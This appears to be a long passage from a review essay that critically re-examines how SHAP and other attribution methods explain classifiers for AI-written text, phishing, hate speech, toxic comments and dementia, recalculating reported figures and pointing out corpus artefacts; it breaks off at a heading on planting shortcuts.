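| SVM | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |
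| *Calling every text AI* | *78.4* | *77.1* | *77.1* | *78.4* |

The last row is calculated from the paper's counts and does not appear in the paper. Of the 3,589 PAN validation texts, 64.4% are machine-written. A rule that labels every text as AI-written therefore has a precision of 0.6442 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.6442 / 1.6442, or 78.4 out of 100. The same calculation gives 77.1 for the 10,000 COLING texts in the team's error analysis, of which 6,280 are machine-written.

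All four PAN detectors do worse on COLING than a rule that never reads the text. Of the COLING detectors, only logistic regression beats the rule by more than two points on PAN. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that the COLING detectors transfer better because COLING is more varied. But these detectors had little skill to lose, since they are at best barely better than the rule on COLING itself, and two are worse.

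A detector can score an F1 near 77 without calling everything AI. On the COLING sample, a detector with a precision and recall of 0.77 would also score 77 but would flag about 39% of the human texts as AI, while the rule of calling everything AI flags all of them. Distinguishing the two requires counts of false positives and false negatives.

The paper gives these counts for one detector, a random forest trained on COLING. It correctly flagged 6,141 machine texts and missed 139. It wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts (74%) and correctly passed the other 967. Its F1 is 81 with AI as the positive class, which the paper's table seems to use, but only 40 with human texts as the positive class. The average of the two, macro-F1, is about 60.

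The COLING competition ranks its entrants by macro-F1. *SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard, on which the best entrant scores 83.07 and the organisers' baseline 73.42. Comparison with these scores is loose because the 10,000 texts may not come from the official test set. Still, the detector whose mistakes the team went on to explain with SHAP is poor, since it flags three quarters of human writing as AI-written.

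### Newer models and a third corpus

The team also collected texts from three language models that neither corpus covered: 1,049 from DeepSeek V3.2, 761 from GPT-5.2 and 228 from Gemini 3 Pro.

| Share of machine texts missed | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM trained on PAN | 0.76% | 23.25% | 0.43% |
| Random forest trained on COLING | 3.51% | 3.42% | 18.40% |

(One sentence in the paper puts the COLING detector's misses on GPT-5.2 at nearly 60%, which contradicts the table.)

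The two detectors have opposite weaknesses, and Pudasaini and colleagues take this as a sign that neither has found a stable mark of machine authorship. Their inference is reasonable, but the comparison has two limitations. The detectors use different algorithms as well as different training corpora, so the corpora may not fully explain the difference. The test also included no human texts, so a detector could get a perfect score by flagging everything. The random forest flagged about 97% of the GPT-5.2 texts, but it also flagged 74% of the human texts in COLING. Its 18.40% rate on the Gemini texts is more informative. It missed only 2.2% of the machine texts in COLING, so something about the Gemini texts led it to label most of them human.

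The results on a third corpus, Ghostbuster, fit the team's conclusion less well. The team used this corpus of student essays, news and creative writing only for testing. The best single PAN detector had an average F1 of 64.0 on it, but combining all four PAN classifiers raised the average to 94.61, nearly as high as on PAN itself. For COLING, combining the classifiers raised the average from 78.59 to 87.13.

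Combining the PAN classifiers should not have worked this well if they had learned only the quirks of PAN. A likely reason it did is that PAN and Ghostbuster cover much the same genres. Pudasaini and colleagues credit the gain to classifiers that make different mistakes and so correct one another. That may be right, but the single detector may also have done unusually badly while the other three were good on their own. The separate scores of those three would show which explanation is correct.

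One detail of their account seems wrong. They attribute the combined detectors' lower scores on one part of Ghostbuster to the encyclopaedic style of Wikipedia, but their own description of the corpus lists creative writing and no Wikipedia articles.

### From one explanation to line breaks

Part-of-speech diversity dominated the SHAP ranking of the measures on PAN. On COLING, paragraph count ranked first and compression ratio second. The team then looked at the random forest's mistakes on COLING.

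Suppose this detector flags a text that a person wrote. In the explanations of single texts that Pudasaini and colleagues examined, paragraph count was consistently the most influential measure, with contributions of 0.091 to 0.250. If these are on the probability scale, as is usual for a random forest, the largest could move a text from 0.40 to 0.65 and so from "human" to "AI". The explanation therefore suggests looking at paragraph counts in the data. The team did this for all 10,000 texts:

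| Group | Texts | Median paragraphs | Median words | Compression ratio, mean | Compression ratio, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine texts, flagged | 6,141 | 1 | 198 | 0.535 | 0.510 |
| Machine texts, missed | 139 | 3 | 183 | 0.724 | 0.557 |
| Human texts, flagged | 2,753 | 1 | 171 | 0.574 | 0.548 |
| Human texts, passed | 967 | 17 | 212 | 0.628 | 0.518 |

The human texts that the detector passed have a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it flagged as AI-written have a median of one. Their median lengths differ much less, at 212 and 171 words. So the detector treats text without paragraph breaks as a sign of AI.

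The next step is to check what the measure counts as a paragraph. Here it is any non-empty stretch of text between line breaks, so pasting an essay into a form that removes line breaks would turn 17 paragraphs into one without changing a word. Cleaning by the people who built the corpus can do the same, so Pudasaini and colleagues call the paragraph count a formatting artefact and not a linguistic signal. Ribeiro's team had followed the same steps with "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

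The evidence that the detector uses paragraph count is good but indirect, because texts with many line breaks may also differ in other ways, such as coming from a different website. A direct test would be a counterfactual edit that joins the paragraphs of human texts the detector had correctly labelled as human, to see whether it now flags them.

The team contrast two groups in the table: machine texts that the detector flagged (median 1 paragraph) and human texts that it passed (median 17). They describe this as the gap the detector learned, but the contrast exaggerates how much human and machine writing differ, because the detector itself sorted the texts into these groups. Weighting the groups by size gives an average of 9.5 paragraphs for all human texts and 5.5 for all machine texts. In groups with a median of 1, at least half the texts have a single paragraph, so at least 37% of all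 human texts and 49% of all machine texts do. The detector gives a great deal of weight to paragraph count, which is a weak clue in this sample.

It is less clear that the clue belongs to COLING alone. According to the paper's averages, human texts have more paragraphs in all three corpora:

| Average number of paragraphs | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| PAN | 26.4 | 17.9 |
| COLING | 7.1 | 3.8 |
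| Ghostbuster | 12.6 | 9.1 |

Paragraph counts differ between human and machine texts in the same direction in each corpus, but the typical counts vary across corpora. A typical machine text in PAN has more paragraphs than a typical human text in COLING, so a cut-off that works in one corpus would fail in the other. A detector can therefore fail to transfer even when a higher count indicates the same class in both corpora.

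The direction of a feature's attribution can change from one detector to another. On their study's project page, Pudasaini and colleagues show a SHAP explanation of a short machine-written passage, displayed as one paragraph. Its paragraph count gets a score of −0.58, which pushes towards "human", whereas the COLING forest pushes single blocks towards "machine". The page does not name the training corpus. In its other example, a human text, the 13 listed scores add up to about −11, but the stated 91.2% confidence corresponds to log-odds of only −2.3, so the page's examples are best treated as illustrations.

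The compression ratio is harder to interpret. Pudasaini and colleagues report that the detector links low ratios to AI, citing averages of 0.535 for machine texts that it flagged and 0.628 for human texts that it passed. But the medians of those groups are nearly equal, at 0.510 and 0.518, so a few extreme texts must be raising the averages. The human texts that the detector flagged also have a higher median than the ones it passed.

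Very short texts are the obvious candidates. Gzip adds about 18 bytes to every file, and a short text has little repetition to compress, so a message of a dozen words may hardly shrink or may even grow. The most common length among the missed machine texts is 14 words. The compression ratio therefore partly measures length, and the team also conclude that it mixes length with subject matter. They recommend a minimum text length for detectors of this kind, which seems sensible whatever caused the errors.

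### Whether different rankings mean different cues

The broadest conclusion Pudasaini and colleagues draw from the rankings is that detectors' cues depend on the corpus. They argue that if detectors were picking up inherent properties of machine writing, the same measures would matter in every corpus. Instead, part-of-speech diversity ranks first on PAN and paragraph count ranks first on COLING.

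The trouble starts with part-of-speech diversity itself. The paper defines it as the Shannon entropy of the word classes in a text:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of words in class k. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally common, and it then equals the logarithm of the number of classes. The team used the software spaCy, which sorts English words into fewer than 20 broad classes or about 50 fine ones. With 50 classes, the maximum is 5.6 using base-2 logarithms and 3.9 using natural logarithms.

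In the paper's table of averages, the measure for human texts is about 2.3 in PAN, which is plausible, but 12.0 in COLING and 13.1 in Ghostbuster. An entropy of 12 in base 2 would need at least 4,096 word classes. No single definition can produce both 2.3 and 12 from ordinary English. The larger numbers look more like a count of the different word classes in a text, though that is a guess.

Word entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses its vocabulary, seems to have a similar fault. It averages 5.1 for human texts in PAN and 5.9 in COLING, even though PAN's texts are longer and use more than three times as many different words. Calculating entropy with natural logarithms for PAN and base-2 logarithms for COLING would explain this.

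If the detectors used the same numbers as the table, the main comparison is between two different measures with the same name. Almost any text of a few hundred words contains most of the word classes, so counting them would hardly separate human from machine writing. The two averages in COLING are indeed almost identical, at 11.99 and 11.97. The measure's low rank in COLING would then be no evidence about whether the true entropy is a useful cue there.

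The mismatch might also have lowered some of the transfer scores. On PAN, human texts average 2.32 and machine texts 2.19. A decision tree that learned to split between those values would classify every COLING text as human, because the COLING values are around 12. This could explain part of XGBoost's fall to 67.23. But it fits poorly with the 94.61 that the combined PAN classifiers scored on Ghostbuster, where the values are just as far out of range. Rerunning the experiment with one definition would be easy and would show whether the mismatch affected the scores.

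Even with consistent measures, different rankings would not be enough, because the same detector can rank its features differently on two corpora. Many of the 38 measures also overlap. The numbers of characters, words, distinct words and common function words all rise with text length, so a tree-based classifier can often use them interchangeably. Small differences in the data may determine which one ranks highest.

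A better clue in the paper is whether the difference between human and machine texts on a measure has the same sign in both corpora, PAN and COLING. It does for 21 of the 30 measures in the table of averages and is reversed for the other nine. For example, machine texts have the more varied vocabulary in PAN, measured as the ratio of distinct words to all words (0.590 against 0.555), but human texts do in COLING (0.626 against 0.608).

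The count is rough because some of the differences are tiny, but it suggests a more mixed picture than the rankings do, with a minority of cues reversing and many others keeping their direction but becoming much weaker. The standard deviation of sentence length is one cue that weakens. In PAN it averages 14.7 words for people and 8.6 for machines, while in COLING it averages 8.9 and 7.9.

### Style and predictability on unseen genres

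In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) avoided some of these problems by grouping related measures before judging their importance. They rebuilt and extended a system from the 2023 AuTexTification competition. The organisers supplied legal texts, tweets and wiki articles for training, and news and reviews for testing, so every test text came from a genre that was not in the training data.

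A random forest that used only linguistic and stylistic measures failed this test. After the team added 26 new measures of style, its macro-F1 for telling human from machine texts was 0.43 in English and 0.53 in Spanish. Random guessing would score about 0.5 because the classes are balanced.

The forest did much better when it also received the output of a small neural network that uses the probabilities several language models assign to each successive word. Macro-F1 rose to 0.889 in English and 0.867 in Spanish.

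To see what this larger detector relied on, the team shuffled one group of features at a time among the test texts and measured how far macro-F1 fell. Shuffling the predictability outputs lowered it by 0.407 in English and 0.343 in Spanish, while shuffling all the measures of vocabulary variety lowered it by 0.005 and 0.011. SHAP gave the same order. The main predictability score had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.145, against 0.018 for the strongest vocabulary measure. It is reasonable to believe this result because the two methods work so differently and the gap is so large.

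For the forest without predictability scores, SHAP gave a clear explanation in which vocabulary variety mattered most and harder reading levels pushed texts towards "AI". Yet the English detector did worse than random guessing, and you cannot tell this from the SHAP scores. SHAP does not use the true labels, so the explanation of a useless detector can look as convincing as that of a good one.

Skurla and colleagues also found that a cue can mark particular language models rather than machine writing in general. In a second task, the detector had to identify which of six models wrote a text. A high ratio of distinct words to the square root of the total word count pushed its predictions towards three of the models, and a low ratio pushed them towards the other three. If a corpus contained machine texts from only one of these groups, a detector might well learn the cue as a sign of AI in general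 and then fail on the other group. This could have happened with GPT-5.2 and Gemini in the PAN and COLING detectors, although nobody has tested it.

Style measures with the same name can also differ between systems. When the team rebuilt the original system's linguistic features for Spanish, they got 311, while the first paper had reported 299, probably because the two teams used different software versions and grouped word classes differently. Discrepancies like the one in part-of-speech diversity can easily arise and are hard to notice from a list of feature names.

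Complex detectors also lose accuracy on new genres. Skurla and colleagues fine-tuned a version of mdok, the system that won the PAN competition, on the AuTexTification data. It scored 0.763 in English and 0.679 in Spanish on the unseen genres. They ran it only once and did not try to optimise it, so it might do better with more effort.

### Surface cues and what lies beyond them

A classifier that uses only simple cues can detect AI-written text fairly well within one benchmark, partly for reasons that have little to do with writing. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva built their main detector from the internal states of a language model. They also trained a logistic regression on patterns that a text search can count, to find out how much of the main detector's success came from cues a reader could recognise. These patterns included em-dashes, formatting marks, connectives such as "Moreover" and words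 that language models often use, such as "utilizing".

They scored both detectors by AUROC, the percentage of pairs of one human and one machine text in which the detector gives the machine text the higher score. Random guessing would score 50. The simple detector scored 76 to 82 on the MIRAGE benchmark and 88 to 91 on the DetectRL benchmark. The full detector scored 94 to 99 on MIRAGE and almost 100 on DetectRL.

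Some of the countable patterns are clearly artefacts, including leftover labels for an assistant's turn in a chat, stock phrases from refusals, and capital letters inserted in the middle of words to disrupt detectors. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva report that leftovers from prompts were among the patterns with the largest weights, along with em-dashes and formal connectives. These weights can be read directly from a logistic regression, without SHAP. They tested the simple detector only on the benchmarks that had supplied its training texts, so its scores do not show which patterns would work elsewhere.

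The full detector performed worse on new kinds of text, but to varying degrees. When it was trained on one of DetectRL's four domains and tested on another, its AUROC ranged from 82 to 99, compared with nearly 100 on the training domain. Some of the signal in its internal states therefore carries over between kinds of text, so the weak transfer of 30 style measures does not prove that every detector learns only its corpus. Most of that signal cannot yet be put into words. Decoding the detector's internal directions gave a polished, formal vocabulary on the machine side, but countable patterns based on that vocabulary fell well short of the full detector's score.

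### Cues that reverse

The most direct evidence that authorship cues can be specific to one corpus comes from a study that did not use SHAP, Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (2026). Laubrock collected three sets of German texts: student chat messages cut to 25 words, segments of local newspaper articles, and summaries of textbook chapters. Each set also included machine-written texts on the same topics. Laubrock trained probes, linear classifiers that take a language model's internal states as input, to distinguish the human-written texts from the machine-written ones.

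The classifiers worked well within each corpus. Laubrock measures success by d′, roughly the distance between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations. Zero is chance, and a negative value means the classifier ranks the texts the wrong way round. The median d′ was 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the news and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well, so the cues were ordinary differences in vocabulary and style.

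A probe trained on the news and applied to the chats had a d′ of about −0.5, which means it would rate a human-written chat message as more machine-like than a machine-written one about 64% of the time. Probes trained on the chats did slightly better than chance on the news, with median d′ values from 0.37 to 0.87.

A reversal like this is much stronger evidence than a change in ranking, because differences in how much a feature varies can change its importance but cannot make a useful classifier reliably wrong. The probe's weights and the language model that supplied its input were the same in both tests, but the properties associated with machine writing were different. In the chats, for instance, the machine messages had a more varied vocabulary than the students' and relied more on verbs, so a detector that looked for long words and nouns would have given wrong answers.

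Laubrock also tested the effect of training data by adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data of a language model, OLMo 2 7B. This improved the model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages, but in the chats it made the model tend to label human writing as AI and AI writing as human, as the news-trained probe had. Other versions of the model received the same conversations with random labels, or with no authorship examples, which helps to rule out fine-tuning in general as the cause.

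Only 61 of the study's chat messages were written by people, and the newspaper segments came from only 14 articles. Laubrock cannot share these texts, so other researchers cannot check the results on them. Most of the machine-written chats came from prompts to imitate a particular student's style, which may have removed cues that ordinary AI messages would have.

Other researchers can obtain the PAN and COLING texts, so a similar check would be possible for both. One could compute all 38 measures with the same code, train a logistic regression on each corpus, and see which weights change sign. Because many of the measures overlap, comparing groups of related measures, as Skurla and colleagues did, would be safer than comparing each one alone.

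## Case studies in phishing, hate speech and dementia detection

Detectors of phishing, hate speech and dementia usually take words as input, so an explanation is a set of highlighted words, and a researcher has to work out what those words have in common. Some researchers do this for one or two texts and others for a whole test set. Only some check their interpretation another way.

### Phishing and corporate style

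Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned three open language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a version of Mistral) to label emails as spam or legitimate. They used about 33,700 emails from the Enron corpus, which dates from the early 2000s and mixes spam with the business mail of an energy company's staff. They also used 6,600 emails from SpamAssassin, which includes newsletters, technical mailing lists and personal messages, and about 18,600 newer emails from a third corpus.

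The team trained one version of each model on Enron alone and another on all three corpora. Gemma trained on all three did best, with an F1 of 0.913 on held-out emails from the same mixture. Llama scored 0.783 when trained on Enron and 0.665 when trained on all three, which the team call a failure to generalise. But they tested the first version on Enron emails and the second on the mixture, so part of the drop may come from a harder test. They report no score for a model trained on one corpus and tested on another.

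Bobe and colleagues then used SHAP's Partition explainer on the best Gemma model. Their main example is a newsletter from SearchSecurity, which the corpus labels as spam but the model classified as legitimate. "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the prediction strongly towards "legitimate" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". They infer that the model associates Enron's formal, corporate style with legitimacy, and that this directly causes its main type of error.

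The example is weak evidence for that. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so when a model calls a newsletter legitimate, some of the newsletter's words must have positive values towards that label, unless the model would also call a fully masked email legitimate. In a professional newsletter, those are likely to be professional words. The same highlights could appear if the model had learned about corporate style, newsletters or computer security as a topic. This Gemma model was also trained on SpamAssassin, so it may not have learned the cue from Enron. The model may not even have been wrong, since a trade newsletter is only spam if the recipient didn't ask for it.

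The team show SHAP plots for three emails. Two are scams that the corpus wrongly labels as legitimate but the model correctly classified as spam. The influential words included "MONEY", "Opportunity", "transaction" and "confidence". The team describe the inspection as manual and call it a snapshot, but they don't say how many explanations they looked at or how many were dominated by corporate words.

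They also examined the model's attention heads, the components that determine which other words each word draws information from. They compared pairs of emails that differed only in a generic greeting, a threat or a suspicious link, and found heads whose attention changed. No pair varied the email's formality, so the experiment did not test the claim about corporate style. The team also did not switch off any heads to see whether the model's decisions depended on them.

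In an audit of the labels, the Gemma model's confident predictions contradicted the labels of 9,834 out of 54,743 emails (18%), which the team treat as potential labelling errors. This is hard to reconcile with the held-out test, where the model's predictions matched 91.3% of the labels. For both figures to be right, more than half of the test emails would have to come from SpamAssassin, the smallest corpus, where the audit flagged only about 1% of labels. Some of the flagged labels may well be correct, in which case the model misclassified those emails and they are a good place to look for an artefact.

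### When the corpus gives away the label

Bobe and colleagues describe their third corpus as containing only phishing, but this is almost certainly wrong. They cite a dataset by a Kaggle user called Cyber Cop, and Hugging Face's *Phishing Email Dataset* is a direct copy of it. Sajad (2025) used that copy in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* and reports that 60.71% of its emails are legitimate. If the corpus did contain only phishing, a model could label nearly a third of all the emails correctly just by recognising where they came from.

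The team's own results also support this. A corpus containing only phishing has no legitimate emails for a model to mislabel as phishing, so the model's precision must be 1. But before the extra training, the three models had precisions of 0.51 to 0.63 on this corpus.

Other phishing studies do have this problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) uses 2,500 legitimate emails, all from Enron, and 2,500 phishing emails, all from the Nazario collection. A model can separate the two sets by the names of Enron's staff, or by anything else that distinguishes one company's mail around 2001 from phishing after 2015. Formal office prose would be a strong cue here.

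Tests on separate corpora can have the same flaw. In *AURA*, Berjawi et al. (2026) kept two collections out of training to measure how well their detector generalises. One pairs 3,000 Nazario phishing emails with 3,000 Enron emails, and the other pairs 39,439 messages from a spam trap with 39,439 from Enron. If a detector has learned to recognise Enron emails, it will score higher on both tests.

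Sajad's study also shows how much the highlighted words can depend on the method. Sajad trained DistilBERT to 98% accuracy and applied LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients to a short email that threatens to close the reader's account. Only "your" ranked in the top ten under all three methods. "Team", "actions" and "to" counted against phishing under LIME and in favour of it under integrated gradients.

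"Security" counted slightly towards phishing under SHAP, the opposite of its effect in the SearchSecurity newsletter. The two results don't conflict, because the models and texts are different, and a "security team" asking for your password is a different cue from a newsletter about security. But they show the risk of inferring a general rule from a word's score in one email.

### Hate speech and identity words

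In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) checked their interpretation much more thoroughly. They suspected that hate speech classifiers react to words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black" regardless of the surrounding text. Their main corpus came from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and had 24,353 training posts, of which 2,027 were hateful. A second came from the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

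They began with a transparent model, a logistic regression on word counts, and picked out 25 group identity words from among its most heavily weighted features. Then they trained BERT on the same posts and explained it with a method called Sampling and Occlusion (SOC). To score a word, SOC uses a language model to fill in different neighbouring words, masks the word in each version and averages the change:

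φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x with w masked)]

Here s is the model's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". Varying the neighbouring words separates the effect of the word from the effect of the phrase it appears in.

The 20 words with the highest average scores over the test posts included "jews", "islam", "muslim", "mexican" and "homosexuality" as well as slurs. They also included "nihon", "niro" and "nitrous", which have nothing to do with hate. These three start with the same two letters as the racial slur at the top of the list, and BERT splits rare words into fragments, so the model was probably reacting to a shared fragment. Few people would think to check "nitrous" in advance, so the explanations revealed something new here.

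As an external check, the team collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing the 25 identity words in equal proportions. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, but BERT flagged 22% of them as hate speech.

The team then trained BERT again with a penalty on the attributions of the identity words:

L = L′ + α × Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the ordinary training loss, the sum covers the identity words in a text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The model can lower the total by making its score depend less on an identity word on its own, while still using the word in combination with its context. For comparison, the team trained another version with the identity words deleted from all posts. They also tried a simpler penalty based on masking a word without varying its neighbours.

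Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated most of these experiments with the original code:

| BERT trained on Gab | F1, Kennedy | News articles passed, Kennedy | F1, Purohit | News articles passed, Purohit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.9 | 77.8% | 60.1 | 70.5% |
| Identity words deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% | 57.8 | 84.4% |
| Simple masking penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4% | 56.5 | 90.2% |
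| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2% | 64.2 | 74.6% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1% | – | – |

Deleting the identity words cut the false alarms from 22% to 10% of the articles. This is good evidence that the words caused many of the false alarms, though not all, and it does not depend on any attribution method.

The stronger SOC penalty did as well as deletion on the news articles and lost less F1 on Gab. Both columns matter, because a model that never flags anything would pass every article. The weaker penalty's gain in F1 over ordinary training (69.5 against 67.9) is smaller than the standard deviation between runs under ordinary training (3.1).

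Kennedy and colleagues also report that the penalty lowered "muslim" by 1,855 places in the word ranking, while "poisoned", "blamed" and "infection" rose. The drop is weak evidence because the ranking uses the same SOC scores that the training reduced towards zero. The news articles are better evidence because the penalty did not act on them directly.

On Gab, almost all of Purohit and colleagues' scores were lower than those of Kennedy's team, but the SOC penalty still helped on both measures. On Stormfront, their F1 scores were slightly higher than Kennedy's, but the SOC penalty did not reduce false alarms. The share of articles passed fell slightly with the penalty, from 91.9% to 90.9%, whereas Kennedy's team had raised it from 92.3% to 95.4%. The evidence for the penalty therefore comes mostly from Gab.

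### Later work on penalties

A penalty could in principle hide a model's reliance on a word instead of reducing it. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, examined this with several explanation methods and two large collections of online comments. They measured reliance directly by replacing words for one group with words for another and recording how much the prediction changed. They then checked whether those words had larger attributions when replacing them changed the prediction more.

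In BERT models trained with a penalty, scores based on masking a word and most scores based on the L2 norm of gradients still tracked the effect of the swap. Attention-based scores became much less informative, especially when the penalty also used attention. It therefore makes sense to audit a penalised model with a different method from the one used in the penalty. The penalties made the models fairer on several measures, most consistently by narrowing the differences between groups in the share of toxic comments missed. They usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

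In the same study, the best attribution methods picked out which of a model's predictions depended most on identity words, but attributions were poor at comparing models. Ranking ordinary and debiased models by the average attribution of identity words did not reliably identify the fairest one. Running the swaps on a few hundred validation comments worked better and usually took less computation. Pudasaini's team faced a similar problem when they compared SHAP rankings from detectors trained on two corpora.

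Kennedy's penalty needs a list of suspect words. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) tried to do without one in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*. Their method trains RoBERTa to classify texts as favourable or unfavourable while penalising the quarter of tokens with the largest attributions in each text. In a review, however, those tokens may well include real sentiment words such as "excellent" and "awful".

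The benefit was small. When classifiers trained on film, product and hotel reviews were tested on tweets, F1 fell by 0.244 with the penalty and by 0.261 when the method chose tokens at random. The standard deviations between runs were 0.015 and 0.020, respectively. Another established method, which uses no attributions, did about as well, with a fall of 0.238.

Harkare and colleagues had first hoped to use attributions to predict which models would transfer badly. They averaged the integrated gradients for the training domain and for the new domain, then measured the distance between the two averages. The correlation between this distance and the fall in F1 was 0.21 when they used a separate model for each domain and 0.007 when they used one model for both. The shift in attributions was therefore a poor predictor of how much performance a model would lose.

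Training models to attend more to the words that people marked as the reasons for a label has also had mixed results. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports that this improved BERT's average score on 6 of 14 tasks.

### Toxic comments and a synthetic corpus

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from news sites and tested it on 4,000 more. It was right 94% of the time, but only 316 of the test comments were toxic, so a model that always answered "not toxic" would have been right 92% of the time. RoBERTa missed 120 of the toxic comments (38%) and wrongly flagged 118 of the non-toxic ones (3%).

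Dhara and Sheth conclude that the model relies on explicit words such as insults and political terms, and that SHAP concentrates importance on a few such words while integrated gradients spreads it over more words. The first conclusion is plausible given what Kennedy's team found. The second requires comparing both methods on the same texts, but they show SHAP scores for just two comments, one that the model correctly flagged and one that it wrongly flagged. Their detailed example for integrated gradients is a third comment, which the model correctly passed. They acknowledge that they did not measure faithfulness, so the wider spread of integrated gradients could reflect context that the model uses or just noise. The top words in their integrated gradients example include "to" and "http".

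Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Ben-Misandry* about what agreement between methods can show. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 Bengali comments in six categories, five of them hostile to men and one neutral. A combination of two language models put 483 of 500 held-out comments (96.6%) in the right category.

The SHAP example is a comment in the "dominance and derailing" category, which covers claims of female supremacy and attempts to derail discussion of men's problems. The word for "custody" contributed most. LIME picked out the same words. "Custody" also has the category's highest log-odds ratio, which measures how much more common a word is there than in the other five categories.

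Nipu and colleagues warn that these three results all come from the same synthetic corpus, so they are not independent confirmation. GPT-4.1 may have relied on a few stock themes for each category. If it often wrote about custody disputes for one category, the word "custody" would be common there, the classifier would learn to use it, and both SHAP and LIME would detect this. The agreement is some evidence that the attributions describe the classifier correctly, but not that "custody" is a sign of hostility outside the corpus, where a divorced father might mention it for ordinary reasons.

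Four Bengali speakers checked 500 of the comments and confirmed most of the labels. This shows that the comments fit their categories, but not that real people write such comments this way. This is a concern because Proebsting and Poliak found that language models left stronger artefacts than crowd workers did when writing inference examples. Nipu and colleagues say that only a test on real comments could settle the question, and they have not yet run one.

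### Dementia and a picture of a kitchen

In the dementia study, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde explained the detector's prediction for each of the 48 texts in their test set, then tested the explanations. The texts are transcripts of people describing the Cookie Theft picture, a drawing of a kitchen in which a boy reaches for a cookie jar. Half of the speakers had dementia. The detector is a BERT model that reads the transcript followed by "Patient has diagnosis" and a blank, and predicts a word such as "healthy" or "dementia" for the blank. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde trained it five times on 213 other transcripts, about half of them conversations and half picture descriptions. Its average accuracy was 83%, compared with 81% for an ordinary BERT classifier, a difference of one transcript.

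With integrated gradients, the words that pointed most strongly towards dementia included "reach", "out", "something" and "cookies". Words that pointed away from it included "okay", "lid", "cabinets", "curtains" and the transcription mark "XX". Partition SHAP also highlighted words about the picture, such as "reach", "cookie" and "dish", along with conversational words such as "well" and "oh" and word fragments such as "ing". Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde conclude that the two methods emphasise similar kinds of cue.

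This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because descriptions of the same picture consist mostly of words for things in the picture and conversational filler. Almost any selection of words from these descriptions would fall into the same groups.

SHAP and integrated gradients hardly agreed on single words. Of the 20 words with the most extreme average scores under integrated gradients, SHAP gave 11 (55%) the same direction. Coin tosses would match at least that many 41% of the time. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.362. With 20 words, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

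Some of the disagreement may come from differences between training runs, since the integrated gradients scores are averages over five runs and the SHAP scores come from one. Rare words add more noise. The study counts each occurrence of a word once per run, so the listed total of 55 for "reach" means 11 occurrences over five runs, in 8 transcripts. "Something" occurs only five times in the test set.

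Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also tested whether the integrated gradients scores were faithful. If words with high positive scores support a prediction of dementia, restoring them to a masked transcript should raise the predicted probability of dementia. For this detector, the probability fell by 0.02 when they restored the top 5% of words and by 0.09 when they restored the top half. For the ordinary BERT classifier, it rose by 0.04 and 0.12, so integrated gradients can produce useful scores on these transcripts. The results for the top half are less certain because heavily masked transcripts are very different from the model's normal input. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde did not run the test on the SHAP scores.

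These attributions therefore cannot show that the detector relies on an artefact, even though words like "cookies" look suspicious. It is also unclear whether words for things in the picture would count as an artefact. Someone who mentions the curtains and cabinets has described the scene in more detail, and a lack of detail could be a real sign of dementia. These words might be a legitimate cue in a clinic that always uses this picture but useless in ordinary conversation.

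### How researchers choose their examples

A striking explanation is easy to find if you look at enough explanations. Suppose that 5% of a model's explanations have a suspicious word at the top by chance. Someone who looks at 20 has a 64% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), and someone who looks at 50 has a 92% chance. To judge an example, readers need to know how many others the researchers looked at, and the reports on phishing, toxic comments and Bengali misandry don't give this number. Dhara and Sheth chose cases partly by the model's confidence, and Bobe and colleagues chose examples they considered representative. A random sample of a stated size would be more informative, as would averages over a whole test set like those in the identity-word and dementia studies.

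Looking at the model's correct decisions also helps. "Industry News" may have pushed one spam newsletter towards "legitimate", but it may also have helped the model recognise dozens of newsletters that people wanted. Whether the phrase does more harm than good depends on how often each happens, which cannot be determined from an explanation of one mistake.

Such examples are still useful for generating hypotheses. For instance, Bobe and colleagues could test their idea about corporate style by rewriting a few hundred phishing emails in formal office prose, keeping the fraudulent requests, and counting how many more the model classifies as legitimate.

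## Tests in which the right answer is known

In the phishing and dementia studies, nobody knew which words the models relied on, so nobody could check whether the explanations highlighted the right ones. To allow that check, researchers can put an artificial cue (a planted shortcut) into the training data, confirm that the model has learned it, and see whether an explanation method gives it the highest score.

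### How to plant a shortcut

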